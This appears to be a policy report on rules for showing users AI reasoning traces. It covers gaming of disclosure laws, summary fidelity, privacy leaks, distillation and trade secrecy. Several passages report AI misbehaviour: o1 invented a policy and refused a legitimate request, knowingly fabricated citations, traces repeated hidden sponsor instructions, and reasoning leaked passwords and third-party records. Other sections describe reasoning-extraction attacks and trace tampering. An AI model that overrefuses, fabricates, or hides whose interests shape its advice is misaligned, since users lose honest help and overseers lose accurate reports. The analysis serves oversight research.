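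*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) describes a search that took hundreds of hours and had found 116 audits by November 2024. The audits covered about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies, though an industry report found that more than 98 percent of those companies use software to track applicants. Not all such software falls under the law, so the gap doesn't show how many companies broke it. The city kept no public collection of audits, and some employers or auditors overwrote old audits by posting new ones at the same web address.

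Enforcement was also weak. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported on the city department responsible for the law. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had reviewed 32 posted audits and identified one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. Three-quarters of test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline never reached the department, which mattered because the department relied on complaints. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

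### The same tactics with reasoning traces

A company could follow a trace requirement to the letter and still tell users very little. The examples in the last column are hypothetical.

| Tactic | Earlier example | What it could look like with traces |
|---|---|---|
| Burying | Hiring audits in website footers | The trace is available only through a data-export request |
| Flooding | A number from 1 to 10 presented as a sum of twenty | Pages of raw text, with one line naming the sponsor |
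| Vagueness | A range reported in place of the exact value | A summary that reads "Comparing loan options" |
| Narrow definition | Employers deciding that a tool is exempt | The company calls the text "planning" and says the law covers only "reasoning" |

Flooding users with text takes no effort, because many raw traces are already long enough to hide things in. A regulator who found the sponsor's name on page 19 would struggle to prove that the company meant to hide it there. The company also controls settings that affect how much a model writes, so it could make a trace longer without editing it afterwards.

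A vague summary can be accurate. "Comparing loan options" would be true whether the model chose the lender for its rates or on a sponsor's instructions. OpenAI's Codex has already produced summaries that were little more than headings like this one. Such summaries need not indicate bad faith, since companies have ordinary reasons to prefer short summaries, which are cheaper and quicker to read.

The definition would probably cause the most trouble. If a law covers "text the model generates before its final answer", an agent that looks up lenders, writes notes, fills in a form and writes more notes may produce several texts that could count as answers. A company might also have one model plan the work and another carry it out, then argue that the first model's plan is an instruction and not a trace. If companies decide for themselves what counts as a trace and don't have to report those decisions,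 outsiders will be in the same position as the students in New York.

An empty reasoning panel would be just as hard to interpret as a missing audit. The model may have written nothing, as can happen with simple questions. A safety system may have withheld the text, or the company may have decided that the product was exempt. Requiring the app to show how many reasoning tokens the model used would at least let users distinguish the first case from the other two. Companies already give developers this count for billing.

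All of these tactics leave the model's own writing unchanged. A company could go further and train the model to write a more presentable trace.

### When disclosure has worked

*Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) examined eighteen disclosure policies from the United States and elsewhere, including financial reports, nutrition labels and school report cards. It found that such policies were often ineffective or counterproductive. According to the book, a successful policy must provide accurate information, keep ahead of companies looking for loopholes, and serve the needs of ordinary people.

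The three researchers' Transparency Policy Project adds a more practical test. The disclosed information must become part of how people make decisions and how companies run their business, and it must change what both do. Disclosure can fail because people can't process the information, companies game the system, or people have no real alternative to choose.

Bertrand and Morse (2009), in *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases and Payday Borrowing*, describe a field experiment at a national chain of payday lenders. Some customers received their cash in envelopes printed with brief information about the cost of borrowing. One version showed how the fees add up in dollars when a borrower keeps renewing the loan. Bertrand and Morse found that this version reduced the take-up of new payday loans by 11 percent over the next four months.

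J-PAL, a research center that promotes randomized trials, summarizes results for three versions of a payday loan disclosure in *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases, and Payday Borrowing in the United States*. The results measure how much people borrowed in each pay cycle.

| Information given to borrowers | Fall in borrowing per pay cycle | Percentage fall |
|---|---|---|
| Cost in dollars | $55 | 23% |
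| Annual percentage rate | $38 | 16% |
| How often people typically renew | $28 | 12% |

For a $400 loan at 15 percent per two weeks, the dollar version might read, "If you renew this loan for 12 weeks, you will pay $360 in fees and still owe $400." A borrower can read this in a few seconds and use it in two weeks, when deciding again whether to renew. The customers in the experiment had already taken out their loan when they got the envelope, so the information could affect only later decisions.

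These are real effects from a very cheap measure, but most of the borrowing continued. Bertrand and Morse declined to say whether better disclosure could solve the problem of payday lending. The lenders also cooperated with the experiment. As Credit Slips' *Disclosure 2.5* (2013) points out, the experiment held their behavior constant, which seriously limits what the results can show about a law. A lender required to print the message on every envelope might surround it with other text or have a clerk explain it away.

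Restaurant hygiene grades are the most famous success, though a less certain one. In 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display the letter grade from their latest inspection. *The Political Economy of Transparency* reports that restaurants with high grades earned more, those with a C earned less, and hygiene improved. It attributes the success to the fact that people see the grades when deciding where to eat, can compare them at a glance, and want to know them.

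Jin and Leslie reported in 2003 that restaurant grades had reduced hospital admissions for food-related illness by about 20 percent. In 2019, Ho and colleagues reexamined this result with better data and could not support it. A very large salmonella outbreak had struck Southern California before the grades began, so illness was likely to fall afterwards anyway, and nearby counties that had not changed their grading showed the same improvement. The reanalysis concerns illness and does not refute the finding that customers responded to the grades. But the 2003 result is no longer good evidence that disclosure protects people's health.

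The payday loan envelope and the restaurant grade each gave people one short fact about one decision. A reasoning trace appears at the right time, next to the answer, but it meets few of the other conditions for useful disclosure. It may leave out what determined the answer, it is hard to compare with another product's trace, and nobody has picked out the part that matters to the user.

*The No Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law* proposes that sellers be able to enforce unexpected, unfavorable terms only if they put them in a standard warning box, with the most important first. Sellers would have to leave out terms that people already expect, so they couldn't fill the box with trivia. A similar box in a chatbot might tell a borrower, "This answer assumes that a bank would refuse you." Someone would have to pick that line out of the reasoning trace, and a company that profits from the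 loan advice would have a conflict of interest in choosing it.

Disclosure may not be the right tool for every problem. *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013) describes it as something governments use when rules, taxes or subsidies prove impractical. A rule against letting sponsors influence loan advice seems practical, but a rule against unstated assumptions about a borrower's credit is much harder to write. The case for requiring disclosure is therefore stronger for those assumptions.

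### Disclosure for people other than the user

The best reply to the evidence on reading is that journalists, researchers and rival companies can read disclosures on consumers' behalf and publish what they find, as happened when users noticed Grok searching for Elon Musk's opinions. Bakos and colleagues studied shoppers who might silently take their business elsewhere. One journalist can do far more damage to a company than one lost customer, so a tiny readership may be enough.

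Even New York's law had some success of this kind. Few job seekers will read a bias audit, but Gerchick and colleagues analyzed every one they could find. They showed that missing demographic data could be hiding unequal treatment, and they published their dataset. They recommended that future laws create a central archive, require a standard format and preserve old audits. These changes would help expert readers more than applicants.

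Traces are harder for outsiders to use than audits or restaurant grades. A restaurant has one grade that everyone can see, but showing each user their own traces wouldn't by itself create a public record. Outside experts would see only the traces of their own conversations. To study other people's, a researcher would have to persuade users to donate them, and would need permission to store and publish the results.

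Disclosure can also change what a company does before anyone reads what it discloses. A company that knows its model tends to repeat a sponsor's instructions in its reasoning traces might decide not to give the model such instructions. That would help every user, including those who never look at the traces.

A disclosure law may change companies' behavior in ways legislators didn't want. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that some New York employers stopped using automated hiring tools because of the law, even without any enforcement. *Null Compliance* describes an employer that said it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in the city. If those tools were biased, applicants may have benefited. But the employers' human recruiters may be biased too, and no law requires anyone to audit them.

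## Choosing between raw traces and summaries

If a law requires companies to "show the reasoning" without specifying raw traces or summaries, most will probably show summaries, as the large American companies already do. In the Arizona State experiment, people judged answers about as well with summaries as with raw traces, which gives little reason to object. There are stronger reasons for choosing one or the other, based on what each leaves out, what it reveals and who can check it.

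### What the raw text preserves

A raw trace is unedited, so it keeps details that a short summary could easily lose. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) includes a test conversation in which someone asks for a study plan to support an application to a Chinese university. In its trace, o1 reasoned that institutions warn applicants about cheating with AI and that writing the plan would be "doping". It refused with a one-line apology that gave no reason. OpenAI describes the policy o1 relied on as hallucinated. Someone who read the trace could have corrected the misunderstanding and asked again, but a summary such as "Considering the guidelines" would have hidden it.

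In another test conversation, the user asked for papers to cite. The trace suggested that o1 could not find real ones, but the model listed papers anyway. OpenAI found these cases by running an automated monitor over about 100,000 artificial conversations. The monitor flagged 91 invented policies and 43 answers with information that o1 seemed to have knowingly made up. Such cases were rare and o1 is an old model, but the user could have learned what to do next from one line of each trace.

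With a raw trace, users could also have any model they trust summarize it, instead of relying on the one the company picked. Tools for finding mistakes also work better on raw traces. The tool described in *When the Chain Breaks* can check the steps of a summary, but in less detail than those of a raw trace.

But raw traces are hard to read. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) measures how long they are, how often they rephrase an earlier step, and how often they change strategy or backtrack. It also tests whether a weaker model can continue from a partial trace. It cites research showing that wordy reasoning burdens human readers and makes weaker models worse at overseeing stronger ones, so giving the trace to a weaker model may not solve the problem. These measures would make poor legal standards. The simplest is one divided by the number of tokens, so a company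 could double its score by deleting half the trace.

Ronacher regrets that companies hide traces, but thinks they should probably be kept separate from what users normally see because they are long and confusing. Newer models' traces may be even harder to read. Forkast, a news site, reported that GPT-6 Astra's traces are significantly less legible than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *safety overview gpt 6 astra* reports no evidence that the model conceals reasoning inside unrelated text, but a trace with no hidden reasoning can still be hard to follow.

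### Harmful, private and confidential content

OpenAI tells developers who build chat products on its open-weight gpt-oss models not to show users the raw trace. It says the trace might contain harmful content or reveal things the developer did not intend to show, such as the instructions given to the model. OpenAI recommends showing a summary instead, written by a model that also blocks harmful content.

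Harmful content can appear in a trace even when the answer is safe. If a user asks how to make a poison, the trace might include part of the method before the model refuses. Hiding the trace keeps ordinary users, including children, from stumbling on such content. It does much less to stop a determined person when the model is open-weight, because that person can run the model and read the full trace. The argument for hiding traces is stronger for the most capable closed models, which may be able to give dangerous information that no open-weight model can.

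Privacy is a separate problem. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a help page for developers, states that stored reasoning can contain private information. This is one reason Anthropic ties stored reasoning to the account that produced it. Otherwise, a shared or leaked transcript might expose the reasoning.

Whether a trace invades someone's privacy depends on who reads it. If a borrower tells a chatbot about overdue rent, a trace that repeats this reveals nothing new to them. But if the chatbot were negotiating a loan for the borrower, a lender who read the trace would learn about the overdue rent. Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) studied personal assistants of this kind in *Leaky Thoughts* and found that letting models reason for longer made their answers more cautious but put more sensitive data in their traces. A law should therefore give the trace to the person the assistant works for,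 not to everyone in the conversation.

A bank's chatbot poses a harder problem because it may have access to other customers' records. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) tested whether models kept such third-party records confidential. In the four model families with a thinking mode, between 3 and 49 percent of complete replies contained protected information in the reasoning but not in the answer. With thinking turned on, the share of Qwen3 8B's answers that leaked fell from 55 to 42 percent, but 65 percent of its replies contained a leak in the answer or the trace. Showing users the traces would therefore have exposed records in another 23 of every 100 replies.

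Instructing the models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning did not significantly reduce these leaks. A company would have to remove the data afterwards, and some of it would get past a simple filter. Most of the models reasoned in English and sometimes translated German, French or Italian records, so a search for the original wording would miss the translated data.

An assistant can also infer private information that appears in no record. For example, it might infer that someone is pregnant from a pharmacy receipt and a clinic appointment stored in different places. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) tested four models on 1,000 cases in which they could draw sensitive conclusions from scattered information. Some conclusions appeared only in the trace, where a filter that looks for names and card numbers would not recognize them. But about 81 percent of the final answers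 also leaked sensitive information, even with reasoning turned on, and hiding the trace does little for privacy when the answer reveals the same information.

### Secrets in a business's instructions

Summaries can also leak secrets. For *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information*, Sam, Robey and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 scenarios in which a model had to withhold information from anyone who did not give a password. When people asked directly without the password, Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers leaked nothing, but the reasoning summaries that Google supplied with them often contained the password.

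In one scenario, a user asks for a campfire story and admits to having forgotten the password. The model refuses, but the summary of its reasoning, shown above the answer, contains the story's title and the password, "EnchantedEvening". The summary appears to have leaked the password because it was accurate. A summarizer can leave out secrets only if it can identify them. Otherwise, an accurate summary of a trace full of secrets will contain some of them.

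Sam and colleagues suggest hiding traces in safety-critical products. They also suggest letting ordinary software check passwords, and perhaps giving models no confidential information at all. Keeping sensitive data from the model is better than hiding the trace where practical, because Green and colleagues found that data in a hidden trace can still appear in the answer. It isn't practical for a bank's chatbot that needs a customer's record to answer a question about their account.

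A business may have good reason to keep some of its chatbot's instructions private, such as a limit on the discounts it can offer. But the instructions may also tell the chatbot to recommend a particular lender. In tests by Maier and colleagues, the traces repeated sponsorship instructions that the answers concealed. If a law let companies remove "confidential instructions" from a trace, they could remove the instruction to recommend that lender, which is the one the borrower most needs to see. Any such exemption should exclude instructions to favor a product or company.

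### Three errors in summaries

A summary has low fidelity if it contains any of three kinds of error. An omission leaves out something in the trace that could change what the reader does. An addition reports something that the trace does not contain. A contradiction reports something that is incompatible with the trace.

| Error | Raw trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | "Instructions: put Lender A first, they're a partner. Credit union is cheaper. Lender A pays out today, so lead with that." | "Comparing lenders and choosing Lender A, which pays out today." |
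| Addition | "Fee page has 15 percent. Good enough." | "Checking the fee page and the loan agreement, which both give 15 percent." |
| Contradiction | "15 percent for two weeks, so about 390 percent a year." | "Finding that the lender charges 15 percent a year." |

All summaries leave things out, so people will disagree about which omissions count as errors. The first summary in the table is accurate but leaves out a line. The borrower has no reason to doubt it, and a regulator would have to show that the missing line was important. The second makes the answer look more thoroughly checked than it was, which might stop the borrower from opening the loan agreement. The third is the easiest to prove wrong, but doing so requires the raw trace.

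A summary that drops an expression of doubt can fall between these categories. If the trace contains "15 percent a year, maybe?" and the summary reports "15 percent a year", the summary has left out the "maybe" and presented a guess as a fact. A fidelity standard should count this as an error, because the doubt would have prompted the borrower to check the figure.

Outsiders usually can't tell whether a summary contains any of these errors. In OpenAI's sample summary about the capital of France, the thought about the city's charm may have come from the model's trace, or the summarizer may have made it up.

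A single fidelity score would also hide the difference between kinds of error, so an assessor would need two. Support is the share of a summary's statements that the trace supports, which falls when the summary adds to or contradicts the trace. Coverage is the share of the trace's important points that the summary includes, which falls when the summary leaves points out. Suppose a summary makes ten statements, all of them supported, but includes only two of the trace's five important points. It scores 100 percent on support and 40 percent on coverage, and a company free to choose would publish the support score.

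### What is known about summary fidelity

OpenAI has published test results for its summarizers, but they measure safety, not how well the summaries reflect the reasoning. It trained o1's summarizer not to produce disallowed content, then gave the model prompts designed to test refusals. In 0.06 percent of cases, the summary contained disallowed content when the answer did not. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that the summarizer for o3 and o4-mini scored 0.95 out of 1 for avoiding unsafe output on a similar test. A summarizer that wrote "Thinking about the question" every time would do very well on both tests, and one that followed its safety training would sometimes deliberately omit parts of the reasoning.

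Anthropic tells developers that its summaries preserve the key ideas of Claude's thinking, but gives no error rate. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) found that summaries were about a fifth as long as the traces and that, in a small sample, a few left out or changed important features of the reasoning.

The experiments that used open-weight traces offer only indirect evidence. Palod et al. and Bhambri et al. had R1's traces summarized and then studied how people responded, not whether the summaries were accurate. Researchers could compare open-weight traces with summaries from any model they can run, but this would not show how well the companies' own summarizers perform.

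The company controls the summarizer's instructions as well as the choice of model. OpenAI's *deep research system card* reports that ChatGPT's deep research feature used a second model, o3-mini, with a custom prompt to summarize traces. A company could remove every mention of a sponsor by adding one line to such a prompt telling the summarizer to leave out commercial arrangements, without changing the reasoning model.

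Errors in a summary add to omissions in the trace. In the earlier illustration, a borrower who saw no mention of a sponsor in the most forthcoming model's trace had a 4 percent chance of having received advice swayed by the sponsor. If the borrower instead sees no mention in a summary that keeps only half of that model's mentions, the chance rises to 19 percent, even though the trace is just as faithful.

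Sometimes there is no summary to assess. In *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer posted a response with an empty summary after requesting a detailed one. In another thread, *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, someone investigating a complaint reproduced the fault on several GPT-5 models. These look like software faults rather than concealment, but a law would have to specify whether an empty summary complies.

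Users also need to know that they are reading a summary. In *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3*, a forum poster who knew a fair amount about reasoning models thought Claude's reasoning appeared complete and perfectly legible. Someone replied that a summarizer had probably written it. A short label such as "Summary written by another AI model" would have prevented the confusion.

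### Summary first, raw text on request

A company could show a summary by default and provide the raw trace when the user asks for it. Most people would see only the summary, but the few with a reason to look further could compare it with the trace. Even occasional comparisons would make it riskier for a company to use a misleading summarizer. OpenAI already specifies a way for software running gpt-oss to return the summary and the raw text together, so the format is not a technical obstacle.

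A rule that gives users the raw trace on request needs to define "request." A button beside the summary would help a borrower who is about to take out a loan, but a data export that arrives a month later would help only with a complaint. Fulfilling later requests also requires storing the trace, which adds to the private information that could leak. A fixed retention period would limit this risk.

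Requests for raw traces are more complicated when an app is built on another company's model. The borrower's lending app may receive only a summary from Anthropic, so it would have to forward the request to Anthropic, which may not know who the borrower is. The trace might also contain the app developer's instructions. The law would have to specify who answers the request and who decides what to remove from the trace.

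### Raw text with marked redactions

Showing the raw trace with sensitive passages removed would deal with some of the harmful and private content without rewriting the rest. The important condition is that every removal leaves a visible mark. An invented trace might read:

> User needs $400 by Friday. [19 words removed: another customer's record] A bank would probably refuse. [11 words removed: confidential instructions] Suggest Lender A.

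The borrower can still find and correct the assumption about the bank. They can also see that something is missing just before the recommendation, but they can't tell whether those 11 words set a discount limit or were an instruction to favor Lender A. An independent reviewer with access to the original could check.

Anthropic already marks some removals for developers. When its safety systems withhold part of Claude's reasoning, the developer interface can return a "redacted_thinking" block, whose content is encrypted. Software can therefore distinguish a safety redaction from reasoning that is hidden by default. The block gives no readable reason for the removal. A law could reasonably require companies to state the reason and the number of words removed, so a company that removed half of every trace would at least have to disclose it.

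A redacted trace is as long as the original, and redaction depends on filters that can miss translated records and private inferences. Redacted traces suit researchers and people in a dispute better than someone who wants a quick explanation.

### Progress updates for agents

Someone watching an agent mostly needs to know what it is about to do. Several of Anthropic's recent models can write an update before using a tool, covering what they have just found and what they will do next. In one sample, the model finds that a program never renews an expired login token and writes that it will edit a particular file to fix this. In August 2026, Anthropic introduced a test setting that shows these updates but hides the rest of the reasoning.

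In a loan application, an update might read, "The form is complete. Sending your bank details to Lender A next." The borrower could understand this at a glance, but would need the agent to wait before sending anything.

Anthropic's version would need changes before a law could rely on it. The model can skip any update, and it writes fewer of them at higher effort settings and in long sequences of actions, when people may have the most trouble following. Developers receive a summary of the model's note rather than the note itself. The law should require the product to show what an agent will send, and to whom, before the agent can send money or personal data. Ordinary software can produce that notice from the action itself, without a description from the model.

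### Which aims each form serves

| What the law requires | Serves | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Raw trace | Learning why, if the trace is faithful; finding hidden influence; supplying evidence in a dispute | Stopping an agent in time; protecting other people's data |
| Summary | Spotting a wrong assumption quickly, if the summary includes it | Finding hidden influence; supplying evidence in a dispute |
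| Summary, with raw trace on request | The aims of both, for users who ask | Stopping an agent in time; protecting other people's data, unless someone redacts the trace |
| Raw trace with marked redactions | Supplying evidence in a dispute; finding hidden influence, if the law protects mentions of sponsors | Quick reading; stopping an agent in time |
| Progress updates | Stopping an agent, if it waits for the user | Learning why; finding hidden influence |

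None of these forms is a good way to check a bill or to judge whether an answer is right.

For an ordinary chatbot, the most defensible requirement is to show a labeled summary and provide the user's own raw trace on request, with any redactions marked. This costs more than providing only a summary, because the company has to store the traces, remove other people's data and answer requests. But if the law required only a summary, without a fidelity standard and some outside check such as a sampling audit, a company could comply with a line as uninformative as "Comparing loan options".

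## Assessing claims of trade secrecy and copying

A company ordered to give users raw reasoning traces will probably object that the traces are trade secrets, that rivals could use them to copy its model cheaply, and that the copies would spread dangerous abilities without safeguards. Companies tend to make these claims together. For example, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes copying as a way for competitors to gain abilities at a fraction of the cost, a national security risk, and a way around American limits on chip exports.

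Claims about secrecy, copying, commercial harm and safety each need their own evidence. Text that a company has already shown to the public is no longer secret, but a rival can still train on it. A rival that copies a model's ability to summarize meetings takes sales from the company without endangering anyone. If training on a trace could enable another model to break into computers, that would be a reason to withhold the trace even if it had no commercial value.

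### How one model learns from another's working

In distillation, a developer sends questions to one model, called the teacher, and trains another, called the student, on the responses. The practice is common and often legitimate. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that developers use it to make smaller versions of their own models, and that OpenAI offers distillation tools to business customers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) uses the term "adversarial distillation" for covert copying, which often breaks the teacher's terms of use. The forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

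Worked steps teach a student more than answers alone. Suppose the student is learning to convert loan fees into yearly rates. Given only the question "15 percent every two weeks" and the answer "390 percent a year", it might memorize the pair, or learn to multiply every fee by 26, which would be wrong for a monthly loan. The teacher's trace might read, "52 weeks in a year, so 26 two-week periods. 15 × 26 = 390." Each step follows easily from the text before it, and the student can reuse the steps with a different period. A summary such as "Converting the fee to an annual rate" names the task without showing how to do it.

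Long traces also contain habits that rarely appear in answers, such as checking a result a second way or abandoning an approach that isn't working. A trace can be useful for training without being faithful. The arithmetic above is good training material even if the trace omits the sponsor's instruction that determined which lender the model recommended. So a company can tell users that a trace is a poor explanation and tell a court that it is valuable training material without contradicting itself.

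### How much the exact trace adds

The companies' best evidence comes from comparing student models trained on exact traces with those trained on summaries. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on November 20, 2026, describes one such comparison. According to webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026), the students trained on exact traces generally did better on cybersecurity tests. After further reinforcement learning, they kept the advantage when they could spend more computation on each question. O’Shei adds that the training material covered coding and defensive security, which matters for the safety claim because neither subject looks dangerous in itself.

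Anthropic ran a similar comparison with traces from Claude Opus 4.8. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a Chinese-language news report, gives the scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 real software problems. The student trained on full traces solved 80.4 percent, and the student trained on summarized traces solved 71.8 percent. The 43-problem difference is large enough to matter commercially, but the student trained on summaries still solved 359 problems. Measuring how much the summaries taught it would also require its score before the training.

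Independent researchers Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) found in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that data anyone can already get from closed models can support copying about as well as full hidden traces. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's finding, though the two studies used different tasks and probably different amounts of training. OpenAI and Anthropic also have a commercial interest in the answer, and outsiders can't repeat their comparisons without the hidden traces.

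A legislator needs to know how much easier copying would be if companies had to disclose raw traces as well as the answers and summaries they already sell. On present evidence, the traces probably help a copier somewhat, at least with programming and security. Nobody has published a comparison for the kind of consumer advice the borrower wants.

### Copying under the present restrictions

Hiding traces has not stopped companies from copying. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, MiniMax, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude through more than 16 million exchanges. Much of what they wanted, including program code and grades for other answers, is available without a raw trace. Anthropic reported that Moonshot later also tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning.

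That summer, OpenAI detected a campaign aimed at the hidden traces themselves. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, dates the first activity to early July. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) reports 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on July 24 and 25, and 15,000 suspicious users by July 28, when OpenAI stopped the campaign. OpenAI stressed that nobody had broken its encryption or accessed its stored conversations.

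OpenAI blamed people working for Moonshot for a "core cluster" of the activity, but was unsure whether all of it was connected. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI published no technical evidence for the attribution. Anthropic had at least described the kinds of evidence behind its own accusations, such as internet addresses and account records. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that China's commerce ministry rejected the American allegations on September 9 as lacking any factual or legal basis, and called distillation a neutral and widely used technique. The ministry's description of distillation is accurate, but it does not address the allegation that fraudulent accounts were used.

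The 16,000 prompts come to four per user over two days, no more than an ordinary customer might send. This is a problem for the proposal to give users raw traces on request. A limit of, say, ten traces a day would be generous for a borrower and would stop one account from collecting thousands, but it would not stop someone with 4,000 accounts. Checking identities would help, but people would then have to identify themselves to read their own traces.

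Both companies have since strengthened their defenses. webindia123 reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2 percent against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning from the current request, the rate fell from 22.9 to 0.9 percent. At the rates for earlier requests, 16,000 attempts would have yielded about 8,640 traces from GPT-6 Astra and 32 from GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI was also taking action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week.

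Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that harvested data fell by around 90 to 99 percent. Anthropic restricts the reuse of encrypted reasoning and runs automated filters that detect attempts to extract it. It has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attempt.

Honest customers bear some of the burden. Developers whose software edits earlier parts of a conversation may have to rewrite that software or let Claude continue without its earlier reasoning, which Anthropic warns can use significantly more tokens. According to 许, the filters block fewer than one legitimate request in 1,000. That could still mean several hundred per million, and Anthropic has charged for blocked requests since September 24, 2026. Toner (2026) told the US Senate Judiciary Committee in April 2026 that the leading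 companies' defenses against misuse were a mixed success, because the companies have to balance prevention against easy access to their products.

These defenses make hiding traces more effective than it was in July, so the companies can say that a disclosure rule would undo real progress. But the defenses also show that companies can pursue copiers directly, through bans and identity checks, and they could still do so if ordinary users could see their own traces.

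### What companies gain from secrecy

DeepSeek and Moonshot give developers raw traces and still sell access to their models, so publishing traces doesn't necessarily put an AI company out of business. Their experience may not apply to the market leaders, though. Both companies also release their models' weights, so they have already given away much of what a competitor would want to copy. And a company whose models are some months behind the best has less to lose than the leaders do.

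The leading American companies have a commercial reason to want secrecy, as OpenAI acknowledged when it launched o1. The safety argument also has political uses. Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic pressed the US government to act against Chinese copying as a threat to national security, and that officials responded by threatening sanctions. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said technology could also solve the problem, which weakens the case that hiding reasoning traces from users is essential.

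A profit motive doesn't make the safety argument false. Anthropic says it gave up meaningful revenue, from trillions of tokens of paid traffic, by turning copiers away. 许 reports the company's view that the industry's incentives favor doing nothing, because defenses are expensive and copiers are paying customers. But a customer building a competing product may later cost a company far more than it pays now. The lost revenue is therefore consistent with either a safety motive or a commercial one, and a legislator has to judge the safety claim on its own evidence.

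### From copying to danger

The safety claim depends on four conditions all being true. A copier must be able to use the traces to reproduce a dangerous ability, and the rule must require companies to release traces of that kind. The ability must also be harder for the copier to get elsewhere, and the copy must lack the original's safeguards.

The last condition is plausible. Companies train a model to refuse dangerous requests and add separate systems to monitor its use. A copy trained on that model's programming work might learn to program well but pick up few of the refusals, and it doesn't inherit the monitoring. The Frontier Model Forum warns that copied coding models may learn "little, if any" of the original's safety training. Anthropic gives the example of Zhipu, a Chinese developer that it accuses of copying American models' cyber abilities. But a copier can add its own safeguards,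 so the danger depends on who makes the copy and what they do with it.

OpenAI's comparison supports the first condition for cybersecurity. The students learned from coding and defensive work, so removing only traces about hacking or poisons would not solve the problem. A trace about a $400 loan is much further from any dangerous ability. But a rule for consumer products would cover programming traces too, because someone can use an ordinary ChatGPT account to get help with both a loan and a program. A legislator could exempt programming and security tasks, but would then need a way to settle disputes over which conversations qualify.

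Safety is a weaker reason to hide an older model's reasoning traces when a copier could download an open-weight model of similar ability for free. It may still justify hiding the traces of GPT-6.2 Astra, even though OpenAI exposes those of gpt-oss.

### Defenses that spoil what users read

Some researchers have proposed letting users see traces while making the text harmful to any model trained on it. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, do this as the teacher writes. A language model normally gives every possible next token a probability and picks one accordingly. Their method adds a bonus for tokens that would make a student worse:

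> score of a token = log(teacher's probability) / τ + λ × estimated harm to a student

Here τ controls how random the choice is and λ controls how much the harm counts. With λ at zero, the teacher writes normally. The developer doesn't know which model a copier will train, so it estimates the harm on a stand-in. Suppose τ is 1 and the teacher would choose "so" 60 percent of the time, "but" 30 percent and other words 10 percent. Giving only "but" a bonus of 1 raises its weight from 0.30 to about 0.82. The teacher then writes "but" about 54 percent of the time and "so" about 40 percent.

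In one test on mathematics problems, the teacher still answered 70 percent correctly, while the student trained on its traces did worse than it did without that training. Making the teacher's writing more random harmed the student as much only when the teacher's accuracy fell to 20 percent. Savani and colleagues' method therefore protects a model with a much smaller loss of accuracy, but the model's owner still has to accept some loss.

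These methods can also make reasoning traces less useful to the user. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Javaraman and colleagues, 2026) includes samples produced by earlier methods of this kind. One contains "fiber fiber Aldo drinks fiber", and another has "savings account vertical straight line" in the middle of otherwise plausible reasoning. A borrower could not use either to check a loan.

Hartman and colleagues propose a subtler defense, which would be worse for consumers. It alters only the sentences that most influence the reasoning, mainly those in which the model plans or expresses doubt, such as "Wait, I made a mistake". They show that if a defense adds random noise of variance σ² to the scores behind each of k tokens, the expected statistical difference from the original text is at most k × σ² / 2. Changing 10 tokens instead of 1,000 lowers that limit a hundredfold, which would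 make the changes harder for copiers to notice.

Those sentences are often the ones a user most needs. In the borrower's trace, "Wait, is the 15 percent for two weeks or a year?" might be the only sign that the answer is unreliable. If a copier with software for detecting tampering can't tell that the trace has changed, the borrower won't be able to either.

Altering the trace also defeats the purpose of disclosure. If a company changes the text after the model has answered, the user reads reasoning the model never used. Changing it while the model is writing makes the model continue from the altered words, which may lead to a worse answer.

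In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) also rewrite traces to make them less useful for training, and investigate adding a hidden watermark that could help prove copying later. A watermark seems less objectionable if it leaves the meaning intact, but the user still isn't reading the raw trace.

eSecurity Planet reports that the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA advised companies to make targeted changes to their responses when they suspect malicious distillation. A wrongly suspected customer might then receive altered text without knowing it. A disclosure rule should forbid companies from presenting altered text as a raw trace. A company that suspects an account can instead withhold the trace and tell the user, so that an honest user can challenge the decision.

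### When a trace counts as a trade secret

Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information is a trade secret if it meets two tests. Its owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. It must also have economic value because others who could profit from it don't know it and can't readily discover it by proper means. State laws and the EU's trade secrets directive use similar tests.

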